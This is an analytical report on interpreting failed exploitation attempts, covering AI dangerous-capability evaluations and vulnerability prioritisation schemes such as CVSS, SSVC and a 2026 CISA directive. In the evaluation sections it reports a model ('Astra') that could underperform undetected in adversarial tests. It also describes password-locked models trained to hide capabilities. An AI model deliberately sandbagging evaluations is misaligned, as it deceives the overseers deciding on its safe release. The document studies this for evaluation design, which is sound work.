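Finally, the model can become more capable after the test without any change to its parameters, because people build better tools and scaffolds around it. *The Elicitation Game* notes that researchers have drawn hidden capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. Goemans and colleagues therefore want a written procedure for revising the safety case and another for taking the model offline. Taking a model offline is of little use if anyone can download it, because copies remain in circulation. They say that a safety case for such a model may need more foresight from the start.

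The conclusion can be much less plausible than any single premise. A developer who is 90% confident in each of the four premises, and whose doubts about them are independent, should be only about 66% confident that all four are true. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats claims as simply true or false, and suggest attaching probabilities to them in future.

### How hard the evaluators have to try

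Goemans and colleagues say that evaluators' effort should match the attacker in the scenario. Limited effort may be enough for an unskilled attacker. For a sophisticated one, they describe a demanding standard in which evaluators improve the prompts, add tools such as a web browser, build a scaffold, and fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task). The evaluators repeat this on practice tasks until they see no more spurious failures (those not caused by a real limit of the model) and further work brings little improvement. They document the process and give records of individual runs to independent reviewers.

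They admit this may still fall short, because a government may own a private collection of vulnerabilities and use it to train the model better than any evaluator could. Their remedy is to set the pass mark low, so that a model that fails the test remains safe even if somebody later gets somewhat better performance out of it.

The evaluation guide from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, takes a similar approach. Evaluators correct easy-to-fix failures during the test so that these don't hide an ability an attacker could reach with little effort. METR hopes a small, experienced team can do this for a model within a month, but calls the work labour-intensive. It also lists research on how large a safety margin evaluators should add for later improvements, so the right size is still an open question.

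The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes the same general position. Its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* holds that identifying dangerous capabilities requires testing models at the upper limit of their abilities, using everything from careful prompts to outside tools. AISI's cyber scores under its usual token cap don't meet that standard, because the cap exists to make models comparable.

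Under the triage rule Czarniak describes, a syntax error in the test is enough to discard a ticket, whereas an evaluator following METR's guide would fix the error and rerun the test. Much of this difference comes from how much time each has. A developer releases a few major models a year and can spend a month on each, but a security team with 100,000 findings can't spend that long on every one. Because the team's tests are weaker, it should draw more limited conclusions from them.

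Evaluators can also check their own methods. *The Elicitation Game* trained models to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password, then tested which techniques could reveal it. This is like testing an exploit on a copy of the vulnerable software. If a technique can't reveal a capability that is known to be there, its failure on an ordinary model is little evidence that the model lacks the capability.

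### OpenAI's assessment of Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company measures and what it must do at each level. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical level, which is above High, if it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels and build working exploits for them in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

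OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High but not Critical for cyber capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI did not claim that Astra had reached that level. Solely because it could no longer rule this out, it tightened network and tool access, monitored Astra's agents, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new controls. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

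OpenAI retired its internal hacking challenges and CVE-Bench, which it had used to assess the High level, because recent models had come close to the maximum score. Goemans and colleagues had built their 2024 template around hacking challenges of this kind. An inability argument depends on the model failing, so a test it nearly always passes can't support one.

The most persuasive evidence came from tests on real products, which experts supervised without offering ideas or directing the research. Astra had web access, the targets' source code, standard research tools and up to 64 agents working under it. It first broke out of a browser's sandbox after 29 hours, so the evaluators would have recorded a failure if they had stopped after a day. The experts then discovered that the build lacked some of the protections in the public version. Without that discovery, the evaluators would have recorded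 a success against an easier target than the one they meant to test. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

In Irregular's tests, by contrast, Astra never broke into a fully hardened target. It solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges but none of the seven in the hardest group. Seven failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 35% on challenges like these. Irregular doesn't plant flaws in its targets, so nobody knows whether the seven challenges can be solved at all. Astra also had public internet access in OpenAI's tests but not in Irregular's. So these failures don't undermine OpenAI's evidence that Astra can break into a hardened browser, since it has already done so.

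It is less clear whether Astra can do this in "many" hardened systems, as the threshold requires. The expert-led tests that OpenAI describes cover a browser and an operating system, and it has withheld the product names while the flaws may remain unpatched. OpenAI appears to have chosen caution given the remaining doubt. That seems right, because wrongly treating Astra as Critical would cause some delay and inconvenience, while wrongly clearing it could give attackers the capability.

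In other areas, OpenAI still treats a model's failure on tests as evidence that it lacks a capability. Astra scored below thresholds that OpenAI calls preliminary on four tests related to the company's Critical level for biology. On one, which involved predicting how mutations affect a human protein, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. A version of Astra made not to refuse requests scored 0.35, so refusals don't explain the low result. On another test, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, close enough that the conclusion depends on where OpenAI set the threshold.

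For cybersecurity, OpenAI now has to argue that its safeguards will hold. Goemans and colleagues call this a control argument, meaning that the system can't do harm given the safeguards around it. Part of OpenAI's evidence is that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. These refusals are also failed attacks, this time on the safeguards, so their value as evidence depends on how good the attackers were and how long they tried.

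The safeguards also make Astra a less reliable testing tool for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may mistakenly flag legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks, and that a flagged task stops if it runs through OpenAI's API. A developer's decision that a model is dangerous can therefore cause more of defenders' runs to fail for reasons unrelated to the flaws they are testing.

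### Comparing the two conclusions

Concluding from a failed exploit that a vulnerability is not exploitable, or that a model lacks the ability to exploit it, requires knowing the test's sensitivity. An evaluator needs to know how often the test would reveal the ability in a model that has it. This is harder to measure than the sensitivity of a defender's tool, because defenders can check their tools against many flaws with known exploits, while evaluators have few models with known hidden abilities to check their tests against.

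Both conclusions are also provisional. A stronger model can overturn the claim that a flaw is safe, but not the claim that an older model lacks an ability. Giving the older model a better scaffold, further training or a larger budget can overturn that second claim.

An evaluator can choose flaws with known exploits, which removes most of the ambiguity about why an attempt failed, and can average over hundreds of tasks, which limits the effect of a few impossible ones. A defender has to assess whichever single flaw the scanner reports, usually with no exploit to compare against. Being able to choose also allows bias. A developer who wants a model to look harmless can choose tasks that are too hard for it, and a software supplier who wants a flaw to look harmless can choose a tool that is too weak. Outsiders should therefore ask how the developer chose the tasks, or how the supplier chose the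 tool.

A developer's errors also have wider consequences than a security team's. If a team wrongly closes a finding, attackers may break into the systems that contain the flaw, but the team can still repair it once someone notices. If a developer wrongly clears a model, everyone who can use the model gains the ability to exploit vulnerabilities in any target. False alarms are also more disruptive for the developer. The team repairs a flaw that didn't need it, while OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. A developer therefore needs much stronger evidence to claim that a model lacks an ability than a team needs to let one finding wait.

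Unlike software under attack, a model might have reason to appear safer than it is by underperforming in a test that decides its release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform without detection in adversarial tests.

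## What a failed attempt should do to the priority of a fix

A failed exploitation attempt can change the order in which a security team fixes its findings, even if nobody knows whether the flaw is exploitable. Most teams start from public schemes for scoring and sorting vulnerabilities. These cover known attacks and public exploits, but none has a field for a defender's own failed attempt.

### What the schemes record

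| Scheme | What it covers | Possible values | Place for a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit maturity, in version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) | Known attacks and public exploit code | Attacked, Proof-of-Concept, Unreported, Not Defined | None |
| Exploitation, in Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) | Known attacks and public exploit code | None, Public PoC, Active | None |
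| Automatable, in SSVC | Whether attackers can reliably automate an attack | Yes, No | Only as an analyst's reason for "No" |
| Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) | Chance of an attack in the next 30 days | A probability | None |
| CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV) | Flaws that attackers are known to have exploited | Listed or not listed | None |

CVSS treats missing information cautiously. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification, a score falls when an analyst confirms that nobody has exploited the flaw and that no proof of concept is public. Without reliable information, the exploit maturity value stays at "Not Defined", and the calculation assumes that attackers are already using the flaw, according to the wording reproduced in Docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0*. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *AEAS* that published scores rarely include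 exploit maturity, so most assume the worst case.

SSVC is a decision tree that leads to an action instead of a score. In its guide to the scheme, CISA (2022) says that the Exploitation value describes the present situation, not how feasible an exploit would be to develop. The guide has no "unknown" option. Analysts choose the most reasonable assumption, so a flaw gets "None" whether nobody has tested it or ten tools have failed to exploit it.

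As *FORGE* explains, the EPSS model uses features such as a flaw's age, vendor and type of weakness, and whether exploit code exists, but nobody checks that the code works. The model doesn't use the results of a team's private tests. Microsoft's Exploitability Index is the rating that comes closest to a judgement of how hard an exploit would be, but it covers only Microsoft's products.

#### Why a failed agent does not make a flaw "not automatable"

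In SSVC, a failed attempt is most likely to affect the Automatable field. If an AI agent has tried to exploit a flaw without human help and failed, an analyst might conclude that attackers can't automate the attack.

That would misread the field, which concerns whether attackers can reliably automate four steps: finding targets, preparing the attack, delivering it and exploiting the flaw. CISA accepts "No" when, for example, a person must direct the preparation for each target. Writing the exploit may take an expert months, but if the finished program works on thousands of machines, the attack is automatable. Gobbles's Apache exploit was of this kind, as Gobbles said even novices could run it.

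A defence that stopped the agent is a better reason for "No". CISA gives address randomisation as an example and says that one effective barrier is enough. It also warns that a barrier stops being effective if another unpatched flaw lets attackers bypass it. Even a well-supported "No" means only that the analyst couldn't sketch a plausible path through all four steps with the information available at the time.

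#### The 2026 deadlines

This field now affects legal deadlines. On 10 June 2026, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) ordered US federal civilian agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and defer lower-risk ones. It sets each deadline from four facts: whether the system is exposed to the public, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether they gain total or partial control. *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, lists all 16 combinations.

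| System and control gained | Not in KEV, automatable | Not in KEV, not automatable | In KEV, automatable | In KEV, not automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed, total | 3 days | 14 days | 3 days and a check for intruders | 3 days and a check for intruders |
| Exposed, partial | 14 days | 60 days | 3 days | 14 days |
| Not exposed, total | 60 days | Next major upgrade | 3 days and a check for intruders | 14 days |
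| Not exposed, partial | 60 days | Next major upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |

When a flaw gives total control of an exposed system and isn't in KEV, changing "automatable" to "not automatable" extends the deadline for fixing it from 3 days to 14. Claude Mythos Preview needed about 12 hours to write eight Firefox exploits from public patches, so the 11 extra days give an attacker a lot of time.

Agencies have limited room to make this mistake with public flaws, because CISA publishes the answers on KEV, automation and impact for every CVE number, and the agency determines only whether its system is exposed. A flaw that a company's agent found in the company's own code has no CVE number, so a company that uses the table has to supply all four answers itself.

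### "No exploit reported" and "we tried and failed"

A flaw can be "Unreported" because nobody has looked at it, because those who tried to exploit it failed, or because someone is keeping a working exploit secret. A failed attempt is one result from one tool on one date, and it can happen whether or not the flaw is "Unreported". Attackers were using React2Shell within a day, but a defender who ran one of its many faulty public exploits would have failed. A flaw can also remain "Unreported" after a successful attempt, for example when a team's tool exploits a flaw in private software that nobody outside has heard of.

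A team that records its failed attempt as "None" or "Unreported" therefore loses the result of its test, because later readers will think the entry refers to public reports. The team may also count the same fact twice. If its tool only replays public exploits, it will fail on any flaw that has no public exploit, so the failure adds nothing to "no exploit reported".

Custom scores have the same problem. Czarniak offers a sample formula that combines severity, system importance and threat, weighted 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The threat is 100 if attackers are using the flaw, 75 if a proof of concept exists or AI agents easily exploit flaws of this type, and 25 if the exploit is theoretical and highly complex. Suppose a flaw with a severity of 9 out of 10 affects an internet-facing system that holds customer data. At a threat of 75, it scores 88. If the team concludes from a failed attempt that the exploit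 is theoretical and highly complex, the score drops to 68, regardless of how capable the tool was.

### Whether proven attacks should come first

Advocates of exploit validation argue that teams can't repair everything, so they should find out which flaws work as attacks and repair those first. Many teams do already have large backlogs, and *FORGE* reports more than 48,000 CVEs published in 2025 alone. Shen and colleagues add that severity scores are a poor guide, because many severe flaws have no usable exploit while some with low scores do.

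Some of the strongest advocates of testing exploitability sell the tools or services to do it, including Cymulate and Synack. Cymulate's *CISA BOD 26-04* advises organisations to validate exploitability instead of assuming it, and to test the defences they rely on. Synack's *BOD 26-04 Makes Exploitability the Priority Signal* argues that scanners can't measure what the directive now requires. The vendors' commercial interest doesn't make the advice wrong, and testing defences is clearly sensible, but Synack's title overstates how much the directive relies on testing. Three of the four answers the directive uses come from CISA, the fourth concerns exposure, and the result of an agency's own attack is not an input.

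The opposing position is to presume that a flaw is exploitable until someone shows otherwise. From 7 December 2026, FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, will require providers to assume that exploits are automatable unless they have evidence otherwise. Hatfield's proposal to treat every weakness as a vulnerability has the same structure, and Dullien's view of memory corruption gives a technical reason for the presumption. The presumption guards against mistaking a lack of imagination, skill or budget for a property of the software. It also adds little work for whoever writes the rule, because the providers do the repairs.

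Presuming that every flaw is exploitable still leaves a way to decide what to fix first, because the directive's table sorts flaws even when every answer on automation is "yes". Outside KEV, exposed systems get 3 or 14 days, depending on impact, and all others get 60. But the presumption puts more flaws in the 3-day group, where a team with limited staff may need the result of an exploitation test to choose among them.

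FedRAMP's notice doesn't define what evidence would overturn the presumption, but a failed attempt by a tool of unknown sensitivity shouldn't qualify. A provider would do better to add a defence that stops attackers from automating the attack or reaching the flaw over the internet, which FedRAMP's rules also allow.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a team can move findings with proven attacks up the queue and still presume that the rest are exploitable. They differ mainly on how far a failed attempt should move a finding down.

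### Whether weak evidence improves the ranking

Advocates can fairly say that even a weak tool helps. In the earlier backlog, 40 of 100 findings are exploitable, and a tool with a sensitivity of 30% exploits 12 and fails on the other 88. If all the flaws would do equal damage and the team can repair 20 this month, choosing at random would fix about 8 exploitable flaws. Repairing the 12 proven ones and 8 chosen at random from the failures would fix 14 or 15.

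The 12 successes account for the whole gain. The 88 flaws with failed attempts each have the same 32% chance of being exploitable, so the team cannot use the test to rank them. About 25 exploitable flaws remain in the backlog after the repairs, all with a failed attempt on record.

The main objection to this approach is that it ranks flaws by how easily the tool can exploit them. Suppose half of the 100 findings are database injections, like the Ghost flaw, and half are permission errors. Findings in both groups are equally likely to be exploitable, but the tool exploits 50% of the exploitable injections and 10% of the exploitable permission errors. Its average sensitivity is still 30%.

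| Type of finding | Findings | Exploitable | Exploited by the tool | Failures | Exploitable share of the failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | 50 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| Permission error | 50 | 20 | 2 | 48 | 38% |

The team would see ten proven injections and two proven permission errors, and might conclude that injections are its main problem, although it has the same number of exploitable flaws of each type. After a failed attempt, a permission error should also stay higher in the queue than an injection, but labeling both "not exploited" hides this difference.

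If all the flaws do equal damage, the proven injections still belong at the top, since a certain attack is worse than a 38% chance of one. But if a permission error would do more than about 2.7 times the damage of an injection, it should come before a proven injection even if the tool failed to exploit it.

*FORGE*'s build failures are an extreme case. They account for 179 (92%) of the 194 vulnerabilities for which it recorded no exploitation, so a queue that treated all 194 as "not exploited" would partly sort vulnerabilities by programming language.

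A failed exploitation attempt is weak evidence, but it improves the ranking of fixes if the team also considers the tool's sensitivity to that type of flaw and the damage the flaw could do. Ranking every proven flaw above every unproven one ignores both factors.

How easily a tool exploits a flaw matters when the likely attackers use similar tools. That is a reason to give flaws the tool has exploited some extra priority on systems that mostly attract unskilled attackers.

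### A worked example

Suppose a team has time to fix one of two findings this week. Finding A has a 40% chance of being exploitable and would do 100 units of damage if exploited. Finding B would do 20 units, and the team's tool has produced a working exploit for it. The team scores each finding by multiplying the probability by the damage, so A starts at 40 and B at 20.

The tool then fails to exploit A. With a sensitivity of 0.3, the failure lowers the probability that A is exploitable to 0.4 × 0.7 / (1 − 0.4 × 0.3), or about 32%. A's score drops to 32, so A stays first even though B has a proven exploit.

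| Sensitivity of the tool that failed on A | A's score after the failure | B's score | Repair first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 | A |
| 0.3 | 32 | 20 | A |
| 0.6 | 21 | 20 | A |
| 0.625 | 20 | 20 | Equal |
| 0.9 | 6 | 20 | B |

B should come first only if the tool exploits more than 62.5% of exploitable flaws like A. Few teams could claim that rate, and those that do may be overestimating it, because sensitivities measured on known flaws tend to be too high. If a team measures a sensitivity of 0.65 when the true value is 0.55, it will score A at 19 and put B first, although A's correct score is 23.

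Tests are most useful for findings whose place in the queue would change with the result. In the example, with a sensitivity of 0.3, A scores 32 after a failure and 100 after a success, so it comes before B either way. If the team only wants to choose between A and B, it can skip the test and start repairing A.

#### What the example leaves out

The calculation assumes that attackers are equally likely to reach A and B. If A is on an internal system and attackers are only a quarter as likely to reach it as B, its 32 becomes 8, and B should come first. Exposure can therefore matter more than the result of the test. The directive's table similarly allows 3 days for an automatable flaw outside KEV that gives total control if the system is exposed, and 60 days if it is not.

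The calculation also leaves out repair time. If A takes 16 hours to fix and B takes 2, fixing A removes 2 units of expected damage per hour of work and fixing B removes 10. Fixing B first delays A by only two hours, so it is the better choice unless an attack on A is likely within those two hours.

Even if both flaws are exploitable and exposed, attackers may be more interested in one and so more likely to attack it. A forecast such as EPSS can help estimate that likelihood for public flaws.

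B's certainty may be exaggerated too, because the success may be false or may depend on access that few attackers have. A person should check B's exploit before the team treats it as proven, so B can score at most 20 on its own.

Finally, the two flaws may be connected. If B gives an attacker the account needed to attack A, repairing B also protects A for a while. Scoring each finding separately can't capture this connection. In *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026), the consultant Rocky Giglio warns that teams that repair only the most severe flaws leave a backlog of lesser ones that attackers can now chain with AI. Giglio runs a cloud security firm and benefits from such worries, but the chains that Mythos Preview built in the Linux kernel support his point.

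### Graded results as a signal

*FORGE* offers an alternative to a result of "exploited" or "not exploited". Its author, Farooq Shaikh of the software company Dynatrace, grades each attempt on four levels:

| Level | Meaning | Share of the 424 applications that ran |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | No evidence of exploitation | 3.5% |
| L1 | The attack triggers the flaw | 19.1% |
| L2 | The attacker gains something significant, such as data or the ability to run code | 69.6% |
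| L3 | Full compromise, such as a complete copy of the database or lasting control | 7.8% |

A language model assigns the level based on the target's responses and state, ignoring the attacking agent's claims. This model comes from a different company than the agent's model. In an audit of 91 results, 92.3% had sufficient evidence for the assigned level. Shaikh argues that security teams could use these levels to check and improve the scores they use now.

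The levels had almost no correlation with those scores (0.06 with EPSS and 0.02 with CVSS, neither statistically significant). *FORGE* at least triggered about 68% of flaws in each of the three lower EPSS bands and 62.5% of those with an EPSS of 0.1 or more. The last group had only about 32 flaws, so its lower rate is weak evidence of a real difference.

This is easy to overinterpret. EPSS forecasts whether attackers will use a flaw, while *FORGE* tests how far an attack can go under favourable conditions. Two unrelated measures may each add something useful, or one may be irrelevant to the team's decision. Finding out would require checking whether flaws that reached a higher level in *FORGE* were later attacked more than others with the same EPSS score. Shaikh also cautions that all the flaws came from one dataset, which may be unusually uniform.

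The levels can only partly sort a backlog. Most flaws end up at L2, so a team would still have to order that large group by other means. *FORGE*'s grading rules also exclude four types of flaw from L3, including path traversal and denial of service, because Shaikh considers full compromise impossible for them. A team that ranked by level alone would therefore put some types lower regardless of the test results.

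The levels also describe a small application that *FORGE* builds around the vulnerable package. The application includes data to steal and places to write files, but it leaves out logins, firewalls and other protections found in real products. An L2 result shows what the flaw allows in that application, and a real deployment might still block the attack.

The low levels need even more care. *FORGE* at least triggered the flaw in 96.5% of the applications that ran. If a team used this as the sensitivity in the formula, an L0 result would lower a 50% estimate to about 3%. But Shaikh warns that L0 may mean the generated application never ran the vulnerable code. The 96.5% also comes from applications that the system itself designed to be attacked, so it doesn't measure how often the tool would succeed on the team's own product.

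A successful attempt should therefore change a finding's priority more than a failed one. L2 or L3 is a reason to move the finding up and check whether the real system blocks the attack. L1 confirms that the flaw can be triggered, so the team can spend its effort on the defences. L0 should lower the priority slightly, if at all, and a failed build should not change it. At an average of $1.50 per flaw, a team could afford to run the system on a large backlog of public flaws in the web applications and libraries it covers, but it does not cover memory corruption in C and C++ programs.

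### Reordering and closing

Weak evidence is enough to lower a finding's priority, but closing the finding requires a reason that doesn't depend on the tool's sensitivity, such as a missing component or a defence that meets the four conditions for a mitigation-based downgrade.

The official schemes call for a repair even at their lowest priority. The lowest outcome in CISA's tree is "Track", which means that the organisation doesn't need to act now but keeps monitoring the flaw and repairs it within its standard update schedule. The lowest tier in the 2026 directive requires a repair at the next major upgrade. A failed attempt can reasonably move a finding towards these outcomes, but the finding stays scheduled for repair.

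Czarniak's rule of discarding a ticket after a failed exploit is harder to fit into this, since it concerns bulk findings from an AI agent, which are often imaginary. Suppose 5% of 10,000 such findings are exploitable, and the tool has a sensitivity of 30%. The tool exploits 150, and a team following the rule discards the other 9,850, including 350 that are exploitable. No team could review 9,850 tickets by hand, so it is reasonable to remove them from the human queue, but not to delete them, because the team could easily keep the records and rerun the tests automatically when a better tool appears.

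### What to record

A later reader can use a failed attempt only if the record shows what the team tried. An entry for Finding A, with invented details, might look like this.

| Field | Example entry | Use to a later reader |
|---|---|---|
| Attack tested | Outsider without a login runs code on the server | Shows which attackers the result covers |
| Model and scaffold | Exact versions of both | Lets the team look up the measured sensitivity |
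| Information given | Source code and scanner report, no patch | Shows what an attacker might now know in addition |
| Budget | Three runs of up to 50 million tokens | Shows whether more effort is affordable |
| Configuration | Release build, address randomisation on, no sandbox | Shows when a change makes the result invalid |
| Positive control | Same setup exploited a similar known flaw | Rules out a broken test |
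| How each run ended | Two reached the limit, one refused | Only two runs count as attempts |
| Furthest stage confirmed | Flaw triggered, no primitives | Helps estimate the work that remains |
| Change in score | From 40 to 32 | Lets the team reverse the change |
| Expiry | 5 February 2027, or earlier after a listed event | Tells the team when to restore the old score |

The model's exact version matters because a provider can change a model without renaming it. Czarniak recommends pinning the version that an automated pipeline uses and, when an AI agent closes a ticket or writes a fix, keeping logs that nobody can alter.

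The record should also include the agent's explanation, marked as unverified. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (Ullah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies and found that none had tested with human analysts whether the models' explanations were usable. It advises using such systems to help gather evidence and leaving the scoring and ranking to people.

### Expiry, retests and review

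CISA recommends attaching a date to every answer about exploitation because the situation often changes. A failed attempt should also have an expiry date. The earlier estimate of how long such a result remains useful suggests four to six months for memory corruption tested with the best public model, and less for a weaker tool. The result should expire sooner if new information about the flaw appears, its defences change, or the system moves to the public internet.

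When the result expires, the finding should return to the score it had before the attempt. Suppose a failed attempt by a tool with a sensitivity of 0.9 lowered A's score from 40 to 6, and the team repaired B first. If A is still open four months later, its score returns to 40 and it moves to the top of the queue, unless a new test gives a reason to lower it again. If nobody enforces the expiry date, A stays at 6 while attackers' tools improve.

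The expiry date on a failed attempt's result matters most for findings that a team may leave open for months, such as those due at the next major upgrade. A finding with a 14-day deadline should be fixed long before the result expires.

A retest before the result expires should use a different tool. CVE-GENIE, an earlier system, had failed on 287 of the flaws in *FORGE*'s test, and *FORGE* at least triggered 182 of them (63%). But *FORGE* made no progress on 89 of the 316 flaws that CVE-GENIE had reproduced (28%). CVE-GENIE rebuilds the original project, while *FORGE* writes a new application around the vulnerable package, so each can succeed where the other can't get the software running. The two systems are also judged by different standards of success, so the figures show how often a second approach gets further, not how often it produces a full exploit.

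Further failures do add up if the tools are different enough. Suppose each new tool would catch 30% of the exploitable flaws that all the earlier ones missed. A scores 32 after one failure and 25 after two, and it drops just below B only after the third, when it scores 19.

A person should review some of the failed runs. AXE recommends this for all of them, but a team with thousands of failures can't do that. Such a team should start with exposed systems where the flaw would give an attacker total control, because a false negative does the most damage there and attackers from anywhere can keep trying.

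The reviewer should read the log of the run as well as the agent's summary. The most useful checks are whether the run ever reached the vulnerable code, whether the defence named in the summary exists, and whether any reported primitive is real. If installing an available patch would take less time than the review, the team should install the patch instead.
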